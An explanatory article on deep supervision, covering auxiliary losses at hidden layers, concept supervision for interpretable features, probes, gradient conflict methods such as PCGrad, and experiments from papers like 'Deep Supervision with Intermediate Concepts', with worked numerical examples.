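# Auxiliary losses on hidden layers as a way to make neural networks learn human-interpretable features

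## Hidden layers, losses and the idea of supervising the middle of a network

Deep supervision trains a neural network by penalising mistakes at its hidden layers as well as at its output. Engineers adopted it in 2014 to make deep image classifiers easier to train. Penalising a hidden layer for mistakes about a feature that people have a name for, such as the colour of a bird's wing, may also push that layer to represent the feature in a form that people can find and read. How well this works is an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on how networks learn.

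### Layers, activations, losses and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a network that names the species of a bird from a photograph, the photograph enters as a grid of numbers. The first layer multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products in many combinations, and applies a fixed function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the last layer, which produces a probability for each species. Every layer before the last is a hidden layer.

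The numbers a hidden layer produces for a photograph are its activations. Each number comes from one unit, and together they form the layer's representation of the photograph. Ordinary training may or may not produce units that respond to recognizable features. In a bird classifier, for example, one hidden unit might have a high activation for a red wing and another for a hooked beak, and later layers might combine such features to identify the species.

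Training starts with random weights and a set of photographs labelled by species. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. For classification, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct species. It is about 0.22 if that probability was 0.8, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more photographs many thousands of times. Backpropagation computes the gradient one layer at a time, working backwards from the output. Deep networks can have a vanishing-gradient problem, in which the gradient shrinks at each step back until the earliest layers hardly learn.

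In ordinary training the loss depends on the output alone. Deep supervision adds an auxiliary loss at one or more hidden layers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision*, write the simplest case as

L = L_output + α · L_hidden

where α sets how much the auxiliary loss counts against the main one. A hidden layer makes no predictions of its own, so the designer attaches a side head, a small trainable module that reads the layer's activations and predicts some target. The auxiliary loss measures the side head's mistakes, and its gradient reaches back through the side head into the layer and everything before it.

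### Why the output leaves the middle open

Suppose that two units in the middle of the bird classifier hold w, which is 1 for a red wing and 0 otherwise, and b, which is 1 for a hooked beak and 0 otherwise. The score for some species is p·w + q·b, where p and q are weights in the next layer. Suppose a second network has two units that hold u = w + b and v = w + 2b instead. If its next layer uses the weights 2p − q and q − p, the score is (2p − q)·u + (q − p)·v, which equals p·w + q·b. The two networks give the same answer on every photograph, so they have the same loss. But in the second network, u is 1 both for a bird with a red wing and a straight beak and for a bird with a hooked beak and no red wing, and neither unit stands for a feature that a birdwatcher would recognise. There are infinitely many recodings of this kind, and a loss on the output is the same for all of them.

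A loss on the output alone also doesn't determine which features the hidden units learn. If most of the birds with hooked beaks in the training photographs are sitting on cliffs, a unit that responds to bare rock may work nearly as well as one that responds to beaks. The training loss will be about the same, and the difference will show only in photographs where a hooked beak appears without bare rock, such as one of a falcon in a car park.

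In the mid-1990s, Caruana observed in *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation* that repeated training runs rarely produce identical networks, because each run starts from different random weights, and that different networks can learn the same regularity in different ways. He also built an artificial case to see what an extra task would do. One task had two internal solutions, A and B, and networks trained on it alone were equally likely to learn either. A second task had solutions A and C, again with no preference. When Caruana trained a single network on both tasks, it usually learned A for both, although it had enough capacity for two separate solutions. He acknowledged that he could not yet check on real tasks whether the shared solution was better, because that would have required interpreting what the networks had learned. The experiment does show, more narrowly,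 that an added loss can determine which internal solution a network learns when the main loss favors none of them, and deep supervision depends on this effect.

### From hints to side classifiers

Researchers have trained networks on more than examples of right answers since at least 1990, when Yaser Abu-Mostafa published *Learning from hints in neural networks*. In *A Method for Learning from Hints*, Abu-Mostafa (1992) defined a hint as any known property of the target function that can also be tested for in other functions. For example, a bird classifier should name the same species when the photograph shifts a few pixels to the left. To teach the network this property, one generates pairs of shifted photographs x and x′, computes the squared difference between the network's answers, (g(x) − g(x′))², and averages over many pairs to get an error for the hint. Training then minimises a weighted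 sum of all such errors, with the ordinary examples treated as another hint. Deep supervision inherits both the weighted sum and the rationale given in *Including Hints in Training Neural Nets* (Al-Mashouq and Reed, 1991), which is that hints speed up learning by shrinking the space of solutions.

A shift hint directly constrains only the network's output. Other work of the period came closer to supervising the hidden layers. *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* credits Suddarth and Kergosien, also in 1990, with the proposal to train a network on an auxiliary task that shares its hidden layer with the main task. Caruana describes what he calls, after Abu-Mostafa, a catalytic hint, which is an extra output whose target is a feature already known to be useful for the main task, so that the hidden layer has to represent that feature. His simulated road-follower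 predicted a steering direction and had extra outputs for features such as the number of lanes and the position of the road's left edge. These features are concepts in the sense used here, because each has a human name and a rule for deciding when it is present. Caruana added them to improve steering and did not argue that they would make the network easier to interpret.

Deep supervision under that name began in 2014 with a different target, the final class label. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, attached a classifier to every hidden layer of an image network and trained each one to predict the same label as the output layer. They called the added loss terms companion objectives. Each one switches off once the hidden layer's error falls below a set threshold, so late in training the output loss is often the only one still acting. They reasoned that if a simple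 classifier does well on a layer's activations, the layer's features must separate the classes well, so the classifier's performance can be used both to gauge the features and to improve them. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method cut test error from 0.50% to 0.39% for one type of classifier and from 0.56% to 0.51% for another. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its test error was 9.78%, against 10.41% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

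GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet classification contest, appeared the same month. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) worried about getting gradients back through the network's 22 layers, so they attached two side classifiers partway up. Both predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main output, and each of their losses was added to the main loss with a weight of 0.3. The team discarded the side classifiers after training, which shows that they were meant to help train the network rather than to help people understand it.

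Lee and colleagues also wanted to make the hidden layers more transparent. Their abstract lists this first among three aims, and they report that the features their method produced look "more intuitive" than those of an ordinary network. They support this with one figure, which shows the strongest first-layer activations for ten CIFAR-10 images, one per category, with and without deep supervision. They did not measure how intuitive the features were or test them with human readers, so the paper is not evidence that deep supervision makes networks interpretable.

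In image classification, the technique became much less necessary as an aid to optimisation. Newer designs, such as residual networks (which add shortcuts around blocks of layers) and batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training), solved most of the problems it was meant to fix. Sun, Yao and colleagues wrote in *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (2019) that modern image classifiers rarely used auxiliary classifiers. When they added simple auxiliary classifiers to an 18-layer residual network, its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 1.17 percentage points. More elaborate ones raised it by 0.60 points, and a scheme in which the auxiliary classifiers also learned to match one another's predictions raised it by 2.38 points.

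Deep supervision remained in use elsewhere, and *Contrastive Deep Supervision* (2022) lists semantic segmentation and object detection among the tasks where it had proved effective. In 2025 the AISTATS conference gave *Deeply-Supervised Nets* its Test of Time Award, which goes to papers from ten years earlier that have had a lasting influence on the field (UC San Diego, 2025). In their slides for the occasion, *Beyond the Final Layer*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) trace the method through edge detection, human pose estimation and medical imaging, and maintain that it can still bring significant gains even in architectures that train well without it. They are assessing their own method, but the two views are compatible, since Sun and colleagues also got an improvement once they had designed the side classifiers carefully.

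### The final label, or a step towards it

Sun and colleagues suggest that simple side classifiers do harm because early layers lack the coarse features needed to classify a whole image. If that is right, final-label supervision trains a layer to predict the species when it detects little more than edges and patches of colour. Wing colour might be a more reasonable target at that depth.

The target for a hidden layer can be either the final label, as in both 2014 networks, or a concept that is a step towards that label. Deep supervision with the second kind of target is concept supervision. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) generalizes concept supervision. The designer lists the concepts, assigns each one a depth in the network, and attaches a side head at that depth to predict it. Conventional multi-task learning is the special case in which every side head sits on the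 last hidden layer.

Final-label supervision makes the middle of the bird classifier better at separating species but doesn't specify how. The units u and v from the earlier example satisfy it exactly as well as w and b do, and a unit that responds to rock might too. Under concept supervision, the loss stays high unless the side head can recover "red wing", a concept someone named in advance, from the activations. The concept still may not get a unit of its own, because a side head could compute w as 2u − v without penalty.

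Some auxiliary targets fall in between. Palacio, Engler and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Classification Using Self-Supervised Auxiliary Models for Deep Neural Networks*, trained side classifiers to predict groups of the original classes, which an algorithm formed from an earlier network's mistakes. They present the result as more interpretable, since a group prediction can support the finer one. In their experiments with an 18-layer residual network, however, accuracy was about the same whether the algorithm grouped similar-looking classes together or deliberately separated them, and with ten or twenty groups, separating them worked slightly better. An auxiliary target can evidently improve accuracy without meaning much to a person, so better accuracy doesn't show that a layer has become easier for people to interpret. The case for concept supervision therefore has to rest on other benefits.

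Advocates of supervising hidden layers hope for three benefits, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others. The most modest is that people can read the layer. Someone who wants to know why the network called a bird a cardinal could look at the side heads and find "red wing" at 0.95 and "hooked beak" at 0.02. This requires the concept values to be accurate and to measure the concepts they are named after.

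People might also be able to correct the layer. If evening light has made a brown wing look red, a birdwatcher could set "red wing" to zero and have the network predict the species again. This works only if the later layers get their information about wing colour from the value the birdwatcher changed. In a network with an ordinary side head, even an accurate one, they may get it from elsewhere. Some designers therefore force every prediction to pass through the concepts, which is called a concept bottleneck.

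The third hope is that the network will make errors people can anticipate. A classifier that relies on wings and beaks should confuse species that share them and do badly in fog, while one that relies on rock in the background will fail in cases nobody thought to check. Palacio and colleagues cite adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person notices nothing wrong but networks misclassify them with high probability, as evidence that networks rely on patterns fundamentally different from the ones people understand. Concept supervision might narrow that gap, but it might not help if the network learns to predict "red wing" itself from some pattern no person would use. This hope is the hardest of the three to test because it requires knowing what people expected as well as what the network did.

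### Reading a network after the fact

An alternative is to train the network in the ordinary way and examine its hidden layers afterwards. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished network. To probe the bird classifier for wing colour, a researcher runs a few thousand labelled photographs through it, records the activations of one hidden layer, and trains the probe to predict "red wing" from them, keeping the network's own weights fixed. If the probe does well on new photographs, the layer contains information about wing colour.

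A probe and a side head can be the same module, but a probe's gradient updates only the probe's own weights, while a side head's gradient continues into the network and changes what the layer represents. The hidden-layer classifiers of Lee and colleagues served both to measure the features and to change them.

A probe does not change the network, so its findings describe the network that people were going to use anyway. But it can only find what ordinary training left in the layer. If the layer has merged wing colour with background colour, the probe will do poorly, and only further training can fix this. A successful probe can also mislead. A probe on the units u and v would recover w perfectly even though neither unit represents wing colour, and it would do so even if the later layers did not use wing colour.

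Concept supervision removes the first limitation, because the designer chooses the concepts beforehand and trains the network to encode them, but it does not address the second. It also changes what a good score shows. When a probe reads wing colour correctly from an ordinary network, we learn something about what that network learned without being trained on wing colour, whereas a side head that reads it correctly shows that training achieved its objective.

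## How a loss on a hidden layer changes what the layer learns

An auxiliary loss affects a layer only through its gradient. Tracing that gradient shows which weights the loss changes, when it conflicts with the main loss, and how a side head can lower the auxiliary loss without changing the layer much.

*Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* gives the objective for any number of targets, with the final label counted as one of them:

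L = λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂ + … + λₘ·Lₘ

Here Lᵢ is the loss for target i and λᵢ is its weight. If the side head for target i is at depth dᵢ, Lᵢ depends only on the weights of that side head and of layers 1 to dᵢ. The final label uses the network's own output instead of a side head. With a single concept and a weight of 1 on the main loss, the formula reduces to the two-term sum given earlier, where α is the concept's weight.

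### One training step

Suppose the bird classifier has ten layers, with a side head for "red wing" on the fourth. During training, a photograph passes through the layers, and the activations of layer four go to both layer five and the side head. The network makes two predictions, one for the species and one for the wing, each with its own loss.

Backpropagation then computes two gradients. The gradient of the main loss starts at the output and runs back through all ten layers. The gradient of the auxiliary loss starts at the side head, enters layer four and runs back to layer one. In layers one to four, the program multiplies the auxiliary gradient by α, adds it to the main gradient and updates the weights with the sum. Layers five to ten receive no gradient from the auxiliary loss, so it doesn't train them to use wing colour. They do adapt to layer four's changed output, but finding out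 whether they use wing colour takes a separate test.

The same rule applies in *Telescopic Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trains a 20-block language model so that people can cut it off at any depth. At every training step, the whole model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the first k blocks also predict that token without the rest. The number k is picked at random from 1 to 20, with each value equally likely. The gradient from this second prediction reaches only the first k blocks, so the first block receives it at every step and the last block at one step in twenty.

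### A network with one hidden unit

A small network shows how the two gradients can interfere. It has one input x, one hidden value h = w·x, an output y = v·h, and a side head that computes c = u·h. Let x = 1, w = 0.5 and v = u = 1, so h, y and c are all 0.5. The target for y is 1 and the target for c is 0. Each loss is half the squared error, so both are 0.125.

| Weight | Gradient from the main loss | Gradient from the auxiliary loss, before multiplying by α |
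|---|---|---|
| w (hidden layer) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| v (output) | −0.25 | none |
| u (side head) | none | +0.25 |

The main loss has a negative gradient, so it would raise w, and the auxiliary loss would reduce it. At α = 1 the two gradients cancel and w doesn't move. At α = 0.2 they sum to −0.4, so w rises almost as fast as it would without the auxiliary loss.

If v and u stay fixed at 1, training ends at w = 1/(1 + α). For α = 1, w is 0.5, halfway between the two targets. For α = 0.2, w is 0.83, so the output is close to its target of 1 but the side head's prediction is far from its target of 0. No value of α makes both predictions correct, because both equal w and their targets differ.

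But u also changes during training. Its gradient is 0.25, so the side head can lower the auxiliary loss by shrinking u, without changing the hidden layer. If all three weights train together in very small steps at α = 1, u approaches 0, v rises to about 1.48 and w settles at about 0.67. Both losses are then nearly zero. The side head correctly outputs 0, but the hidden value is further from 0 than when training began.

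This escape is complete only because the network has a single input, whose target is 0. A side head that must output 1 for some photographs and 0 for others has to respond to something in the layer. But it can still rescale the layer's values. If the layer represents "red wing" as 0.01, a side head with u = 100 turns that into the required 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a training method that includes a further loss on the hidden value itself. This loss rises as the value moves away from a fixed positive number when the concept is present, or from the negative of that number when it is absent. Rescaling in the side head can't reduce this loss, because it is computed directly from the hidden value.

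### A second hidden unit

Suppose the small network now has two hidden values, h₁ = w₁·x and h₂ = w₂·x, with both weights starting at 0.5. The output depends only on h₁, and the side head depends only on h₂. The main gradient on the pair (w₁, w₂) is (−0.5, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is (0, +0.5), so the two don't cancel. With the output and side-head weights held fixed, w₁ rises to 1, w₂ falls to 0, and both losses fall to zero. The value of α now affects only how quickly w₂ reaches 0.

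In a real network, the output and the side head both initially depend on a mixture of hidden units. When each computes a weighted sum of the hidden values, their gradients on those values conflict only to the extent that the two sets of weights overlap. A layer with hundreds of units usually has room for two sums that barely overlap, so learning a concept need not interfere with the main task. The two losses still conflict if both predictions depend on the same combination of units but require it to take different values.

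With the second unit, the network predicts the concept perfectly, but its output does not depend on h₂, the unit that holds the concept. Setting h₂ by hand would not change the output. The arrangement that lets both losses reach zero most easily is therefore useless to anyone who wants to correct the network by changing a concept.

### How strong the side head should be

A linear side head computes a weighted sum of the activations and may convert it to a probability with a fixed function. It can predict "red wing" accurately only if the concept lies along a single direction in the layer. A side head with its own hidden layers can decode more complicated encodings. Suppose exactly one of two units is active when a wing is red, and both or neither are active when it isn't. No weighted sum of the two units separates red wings from the rest, but a small network can. A strong side head can therefore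 reach a low loss without changing this encoding, while a linear one can succeed only if its gradient changes the layer. This is a reason to use a linear side head on a layer that people are meant to read.

Most research on side-head strength aimed to train networks without sending gradients through all their layers. In this approach, called local learning, each block of layers has its own side head and loss, and no gradient crosses from one block to another. It shows what auxiliary losses do without the main loss to correct them. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Supervised Local Learning with Augmented Auxiliary Networks*, trained a 32-layer image network this way on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 91.12% with two-layer side heads and 93.47% with six-layer ones, close to the 93.73% of ordinary training. The deeper the side heads, the more closely the hidden layers resembled those of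 an ordinarily trained network. That is good for accuracy, but it also means that a strong side head did less to change what the layers learned. Depth may not fully explain these results, because the side heads copied the structure of later layers in the same network, and plainer ones of equal depth that needed similar computation did worse.

*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of side head in language models with 125 million and 400 million parameters. Local learning gave a higher loss than ordinary training. Adding a Transformer block, the standard building block of language models, to each side head removed 22% to 41% of the difference. But the losses of all the blocks fell together, and later blocks still hardly improved on the first. Moon and colleagues suggest that the stronger side head made existing features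 easier to decode without changing the underlying pattern of training. They ran each configuration once, and the stronger side heads also used more parameters and computation.

Neither study used concepts as targets, so the case for linear side heads rests mostly on the reasoning above. There is better evidence that training the side head alone is not enough. Zhang and colleagues examined models trained with a loss at only three depths, and measured their perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so lower is better) when cut off at different depths. Perplexity was about 20 at the trained depths and between 100 and 100,000 at all others. Most of the increase came from output heads that had never been trained for those depths. But retraining only the heads still left the shortened models with about six times the perplexity of models whose blocks had been trained for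 the same depth.

Even when the gradient reaches the layer, it may teach the layer something the designer did not intend. Moon and colleagues added a second objective to the side head's task, which rewards picking the true continuation of a text from among false ones. The network could do this by recognising the document and the position in it, without learning anything about what would come next. With the same strong side head, adding this objective widened the gap to ordinary training from 0.028 to 0.154 nats per token (nats are the units of cross-entropy with natural logarithms).

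### Choosing the weight

Designers usually choose α by trial and set it below 1. *Integrating Local Detail and Global Context* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing bone tumours, uses 0.4 so that the final output remains the main objective. The system's three side heads also have individual weights, which are smaller nearer the output because layers there already receive strong gradients. In *GET* (2026), a method for outlining structures in medical images, 0.5 worked best. These values don't transfer well between projects, because a weight's effect depends on how large the losses are before weighting.

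If the species loss averages 2 and the concept loss averages 0.02, a weight of 1 makes the concept loss about 1% of the total. To balance the losses, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) multiplies each auxiliary loss by the running average of the main loss and divides it by its own running average. In this example, that would multiply the concept loss by 100. The method also gradually raises the weight of one auxiliary loss from 0 to full strength so that it doesn't disturb the early learning of concepts. Rescaling makes the losses comparable in size, but their gradients may still differ greatly.

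The weight on the auxiliary loss also determines which goal the network meets less well when it cannot meet both. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains that in concept models, this weight trades the accuracy of the concepts against the accuracy of the final label. Training the network on concepts and labels together often gives the best classification, but the learned concepts can drift from their intended meanings.

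Sharing layers can hurt performance even when every target is the same. When Zhang and colleagues gave equal weight to the full model and the shortened one, the full model reached a perplexity of 14.99, compared with 13.98 for a separately trained model of the same size. When they trained only three depths instead of all twenty, the full model improved to 14.65 in a single run, but it no longer worked at the other depths.

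### Detecting and reducing conflict

A fixed loss weight stays the same even if the two losses agree on one batch of photographs and conflict on the next. Researchers measure this agreement with the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions, as in the network with one hidden unit, and 0 when they are perpendicular, as in the network with two hidden units.

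According to *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019), a similarity of −1 between the gradients of the auxiliary and main losses means that the auxiliary target works against the main task, and 0 means that it has no effect. A similarity of 1 doesn't help either, because the auxiliary target then teaches the same features as the main one. The best auxiliary targets should therefore fall between 0 and 1. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues used this measure in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) to detect when an auxiliary loss helps the main task and when it starts to hurt. They proved that training with their method still converges to critical points of the main loss, where its gradient is zero.

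Another approach, PCGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), alters the gradients themselves. When two gradients have a negative cosine similarity, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. Suppose the main gradient on two weights is (−0.5, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is (0.3, 0.4). Their cosine similarity is −0.6. PCGrad changes the auxiliary gradient to (0, 0.4), which no longer affects the first weight, and changes the main gradient to (−0.32, 0.24), which is perpendicular to the original auxiliary gradient.

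PCGrad does not help the network with one hidden unit. Two opposed gradients on a single weight have no perpendicular part, so PCGrad would reduce both to zero and leave w unchanged, whatever the value of α. For larger networks, *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad's proof of convergence covers only two tasks with convex losses, a condition that deep networks do not meet. With more tasks, the results depend on making the projections in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right. The paper proposes an alternative, CAGrad, which looks for a step that lowers both the average loss and each individual loss. *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024) describes two other methods related to PCGrad. Gradient Sign Dropout randomly discards one of two conflicting gradients,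 and Gradient Vaccine also brings gradients closer together when they already partly agree.

All of these methods need some caution when the auxiliary loss supervises concepts. Du and colleagues prove a guarantee about the main task, which is reasonable if the auxiliary loss is only there to help with that task. But someone supervising concepts also wants "hooked beak" to be readable from the layer. If the network has been recognising falcons by the bare rock in their photographs, the part of the concept gradient that opposes the main loss may be the part that would teach the layer to detect beaks. Removing it would protect accuracy on the training photographs but leave the network relying on the rock.

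### The same loss at every depth

Attaching the final-label loss to every layer, as Lee and colleagues did in 2014, may make early layers specialise too soon. *Contrastive Deep Supervision* argues that the early layers of an image network normally learn general features such as edges and colours, and that a label loss biases them towards the task. It instead uses a contrastive loss at the hidden layers. The program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by shifting or removing the colours. The loss falls when a side head gives similar outputs for the two copies and different outputs for different photographs. The final layer still learns from the labels.

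| Test | Loss at the output only | Label loss at hidden layers too | Contrastive loss at hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer residual network, accuracy | 77.45% | 78.30% | 80.84% |
| ImageNet, 18-layer residual network, accuracy | 69.21% | 69.54% | 72.85% |
| ImageNet, 50-layer residual network, accuracy | 75.30% | 75.37% | 78.25% |
| COCO object detection (Faster R-CNN), average precision | 37.4 | 37.3 | 38.3 |

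The label loss did little harm here. It helped on CIFAR-100 and made almost no difference on ImageNet with the deeper network. With the 18-layer network, it brought a small gain on ImageNet, where Sun and colleagues had seen a decline. The contrastive loss did better in every row, which fits the argument about early specialisation but doesn't prove it, because learning from altered copies of photographs can improve a network for other reasons.

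Ma and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect by training linear probes on every layer of finished networks. They found that most previous local-learning methods beat ordinary training in the first layers but did much worse in the middle and final layers. The early features had become good at separating the classes but were poor inputs for later layers. Moon and colleagues saw something similar in language models, where the first of four blocks reached almost the same loss as all four together. The effect is probably weaker in ordinary deep supervision, where the main loss also sends a gradient to the early layers.

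*iMacHSR* (Kou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the view that using the same loss at hidden layers and the output makes hidden layers favour output-specific features too early. Its method gives hidden layers a different loss, which rewards them for sharing information with the labels, and penalises overconfident activations. The method was tested on labelling every pixel of street scenes, scored by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. On Cityscapes, one model's score rose from 43.76% to 47.78%, which the abstract reports as a relative gain of 9.19%. The same model gained only 0.11 points on CamVid, and a different model's score fell slightly on a third dataset, from 24.74% to 24.20%.

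These comparisons cannot show that identical losses were the problem, since Kou and colleagues compared their method only with training on the output loss alone. They got their best results when they supervised layers close to the input, so supervising early layers is not harmful in itself. Any harm depends on the target. In *Contrastive Deep Supervision*, where the target concerns general properties of images, the placement of the side heads hardly affected accuracy, which ranged from 80.99% to 81.31% on CIFAR-100 across four placements.

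Moon and colleagues found a target for which the position did matter. They trained side heads to predict the token after next as well as the next one. In a model with four blocks and 400 million parameters, adding this second prediction only at the first block reduced the gap to ordinary training from 0.075 to 0.062 nats per token, while adding it at every side head increased the gap to 0.086. They think information about more distant tokens is useful in early layers, where many layers remain to use it, but interferes with predicting the next token in later layers.

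The side head must be deep enough in the network for the layers before it to compute the concept. Recognising a "red wing", for example, requires finding the wing as well as detecting red. If a linear side head is attached to a layer that detects only edges and patches of colour, it can lower its loss by responding to any large red patch, including a bird feeder. A few layers later, the network may be able to distinguish the wing from the feeder.

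## Why supervising intermediate steps can improve learning and generalisation

A concept loss can help the main task by ruling out networks that fit the training data using the wrong intermediate features. This matters when many networks fit the training data but few of them work on new data. The loss can also split a function that is hard to learn into two easier ones, which helps when training struggles to find a good network at all.

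### Two networks that fit the same data

*Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* illustrates wrong routes with a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, one hidden value h and one output y:

h = max(0, w₁·x + b₁)

y = max(0, w₂·h + b₂)

The training data consist of x = 1, 2 and 3, each with a target of 0. Suppose the true model has w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3, b₁ = −2 and b₂ = −7. A wrong model with w₁ = 3, w₂ = 1, b₁ = −1 and b₂ = −10 fits the same data. (The paper prints w₁ and w₂ the other way round in both models, apparently by mistake. The hidden values it gives for the true model, 0, 0 and 1, come out only if the two are swapped.)

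| x | h in the true model | y in the true model | h in the wrong model | y in the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 (training) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 (training) | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 (new) | 2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 (new) | 3 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

The output loss is zero for both models, so minimising it does not favour the true one. If the training data also include the correct hidden values, the wrong model has a large loss because it produces 2, 5 and 8 instead of 0, 0 and 1.

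Even with the hidden values, the training data doesn't determine the true model. A network with the correct first layer but w₂ = 10 and b₂ = −10 matches every hidden value and output in the training data, but it outputs 10 at x = 4, a larger error than that of the wrong model in the table.

The example also compares h with its target directly. If a side head predicts the target from h instead, the outcome depends on what the side head can compute. A linear side head cannot map 2, 5 and 8 to 0, 0 and 1, because linear functions keep evenly spaced numbers evenly spaced. A side head that computes max(0, (h − 5)/3) does produce these values, so the wrong model would have zero loss on both targets.

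### When a concept rules out wrong solutions

The paper defines an intermediate concept as a necessary condition of the final label, meaning that a function T gives the concept's value for every value of the final label. "Container" is an intermediate concept for "cup", since every cup is a container. In the bird classifier, "hooked beak" qualifies if every species either always has one or never does. "Red wing" may not, because in some species only the males are red. The small network example motivates the theory, but its hidden value h doesn't meet the definition, since y is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 3 while h is 0 at one and 1 at the other. A looser definition allows exceptions, requiring only that one value of the concept have a probability of at least 1 − ε for each final label.

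A concept loss can improve generalisation by ruling out networks that fit the training data but do poorly on new data. Let H be all the weight settings that give a low loss on the training data, and let F be the part of H that also gives a low loss on new data. The paper assumes that training is equally likely to end anywhere in H, so the chance of getting a network that generalises is the size of F divided by the size of H. If H has size 100 and F has size 10, the chance is 10%. A concept loss keeps only the settings whose early layers also predict the concept. If that removes 60 of the 90 settings that don't generalise and none of the 10 that do, the chance rises to 10 in 40, or 25%.

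Whether the concept loss rules out any networks depends on the layer where it is applied. A side head on the last layer could infer the beak from the species. Any network that gets the species right on the training photographs would then get the beaks right too, so the concept loss would exclude none of them. The paper's first proposition is that supervising a concept at the same depth as the final label, or deeper, leaves the chance of generalising unchanged. The second is that there is some earlier depth where supervising the concept makes the chance at least as high as it was without the concept. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, and the proof doesn't identify which depth to choose.

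The reasoning also has a gap, because the proof allows side heads to compute any function. A side head that powerful could be attached to an early layer, copy all the later layers, work out the species and look up its beak, so the concept loss would again exclude nothing. An improvement therefore requires a side head too weak to compute what the later layers compute. The paper's experiments use simple side heads, which average each feature over the image and pass the result through a fully connected layer.

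*Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* acknowledges other limits. The assumption that training is equally likely to end anywhere in H seems to conflict with evidence that large image networks generalise well even after overfitting their training data. The paper argues that a very large training set makes H nearly coincide with F. If so, intermediate concepts should help most when data are scarce, or when the training and test images come from different sources. The first proposition also requires loss functions under which a nearly correct final answer implies a nearly correct concept. When a concept has exceptions, the theory no longer guarantees that concepts should be ordered from coarse to fine.

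### From rendered cars to photographs

The main experiment in the paper trained a 25-layer network to find 36 named points on a car, such as the corners of the windscreen. The training set contained 600,000 images rendered from 3D models of cars, so the rendering program could supply every concept label automatically. The test set was 2,040 photographs of cars on real roads. Successively deeper layers predicted the direction the car faced, which points were hidden from view, the 3D positions of the points, and their 2D positions in the image. A predicted 2D position counted as correct if its distance from the true position was within 10% of the length of the image's longer side.

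| Arrangement of the losses | 2D accuracy, all cars | 2D accuracy, fully visible cars | 3D accuracy, fully visible cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four at the last layer | 80.6% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Intended order, at increasing depths | 85.0% | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Visibility and 3D positions swapped | 84.5% | 91.9% | 94.2% |
| Order fully reversed | 25.6% | 30.4% | 54.8% |

The networks in the first two rows were trained on the same labels, so the 4.4-point difference in accuracy on all cars came from where the losses were applied. Supervising more concepts also raised accuracy on all cars, from 80.7% with only the 3D and 2D losses, at separate depths, to 83.4% with visibility added and 85.0% with the car's direction added as well. When every supervised layer had to predict the final 2D positions instead, accuracy on fully visible cars was 45.2%, compared with 88.4% for a network with a single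 loss at its output.

The results do not fully match the theory. According to the first proposition, moving all the concepts to the last layer should make them useless, but on cars cut off by the edge of the photograph, that arrangement got 72.6%, against 62.6% for 2D supervision alone. The prediction held up better on a second set of photographs, PASCAL VOC, where fully visible cars gave 76.7% with 2D supervision alone, 75.9% with all the concepts at the last layer and 81.8% with the concepts at increasing depths. Adding concepts did not always help on PASCAL VOC either. For partly hidden cars, the network with only 3D and 2D losses got 61.0%, and the one with all four losses got 59.0%.

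The collapse in the last row of the table probably has a simpler explanation than the theory. Reversing the order moves the 2D positions to the shallowest side head, so the network has to compute its hardest output with the fewest layers. Swapping the two concepts in the middle lowered performance by only half a point. An earlier version of the work, *Deep Supervision with Shape Concepts for Occlusion-Aware 3D Object Parsing* (Li, Zia and colleagues, 2016), found that the exact spacing of the losses mattered little. Accuracy varied by at most 2% as long as more than ten layers came before the first loss and more than two layers separated each loss from the next.

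Cars do not meet the strict definition, since the 2D positions alone don't determine the 3D ones. CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, meets it because each class belongs to exactly one of 20 broader groups. The paper trained a 20-layer network on the classes and added the broader group as a target at layer 16, which lowered the error from 23.31% to 22.46%. With both losses at the last layer, the error was 23.26%, almost the same as without group labels, as the first proposition predicts. Giving each training image a random group instead raised the error to 27.53%. An extra loss therefore doesn't help regardless of its target, and the random groups raised the error about five times as much as the real groups lowered it. However, the gain of 0.85 points is small, and the paper gives only one figure for each method.

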